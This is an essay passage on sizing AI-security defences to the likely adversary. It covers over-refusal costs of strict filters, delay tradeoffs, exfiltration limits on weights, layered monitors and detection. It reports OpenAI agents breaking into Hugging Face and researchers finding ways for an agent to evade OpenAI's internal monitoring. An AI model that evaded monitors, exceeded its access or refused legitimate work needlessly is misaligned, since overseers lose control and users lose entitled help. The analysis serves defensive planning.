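American estimators in the 1950s leaned towards the worst case because they thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean more insurance than necessary. Garthoff objects that they rarely considered how the Soviet Union might respond to American policy. If one side builds a thousand missiles as insurance, the other may do the same, leaving both in more danger than before. Better security on an AI company's servers doesn't have this effect, so planning for too strong a thief mostly wastes money and time.

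Planning for expert adversaries can block much more legitimate work without preventing much more harm. Suppose a filter that stops novices from getting help with weapons also blocks one legitimate biology question in 1,000, while a filter strict enough to slow down experts blocks one in 20. If scientists ask a million legitimate questions a week, the strict filter blocks 50,000 of them instead of 1,000. Experts who want to do harm can switch to an open model, so the extra refusals may achieve very little.

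Delay is harder to judge. If postponing a model by a month lowers the chance of an irreversible disaster by one in a thousand, the delay is worthwhile if the disaster would be worse than losing 1,000 months, or about 83 years, of the model's benefits. Most people would say that human extinction is far worse than that. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and the delay could fail to lower the risk, or even raise it, if a less careful company uses the month to take the lead.

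Planners can usually correct an overestimate of an adversary more easily than an underestimate. A company can relax a filter once it learns that the danger was smaller than it thought, but it can't recover stolen model weights. Planners therefore have good reason to lean towards caution where precautions are reversible and don't provoke anyone.

### Defences that work either way

Some defences, such as a limit on how much data can leave a company's servers, hold up fairly well against an excellent attacker and even better against a careless one. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, and a thief can't take out more than 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm. Even a perfect thief then needs 100 days, during which the company may change its systems or find the intrusion by chance. If the thief also has a 2 percent chance each day of making a mistake that gives him away, he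 has only a 13 percent chance of finishing undetected, and the company doesn't have to predict what the mistake will be.

Using several layers of defence has a similar advantage, since an attacker has to get past all of them and can make a mistake at each one. A monitor, a locked-down network and a person who must approve large transfers make better layers than three copies of one monitor, because copies of a model share blind spots. The layers also need to be strong enough to delay a competent attacker, or they only protect against clumsy ones.

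Detection is most useful when someone can act on it in time. Japanese police found traces of sarin near Aum's main compound in late 1994, but they were still preparing to raid it when the cult attacked the subway. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Defenders make mistakes as readily as attackers do. In October 2026, METR reported that researchers testing OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. METR also reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began.

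Recovery helps even when every other defense fails. A company that keeps clean copies of its software offline can rebuild after an attack, and a hospital that can run for a day without its AI has time to switch off a system that misbehaves. Neither has to predict who will attack or how well. But some losses can't be reversed, such as the theft of a secret.
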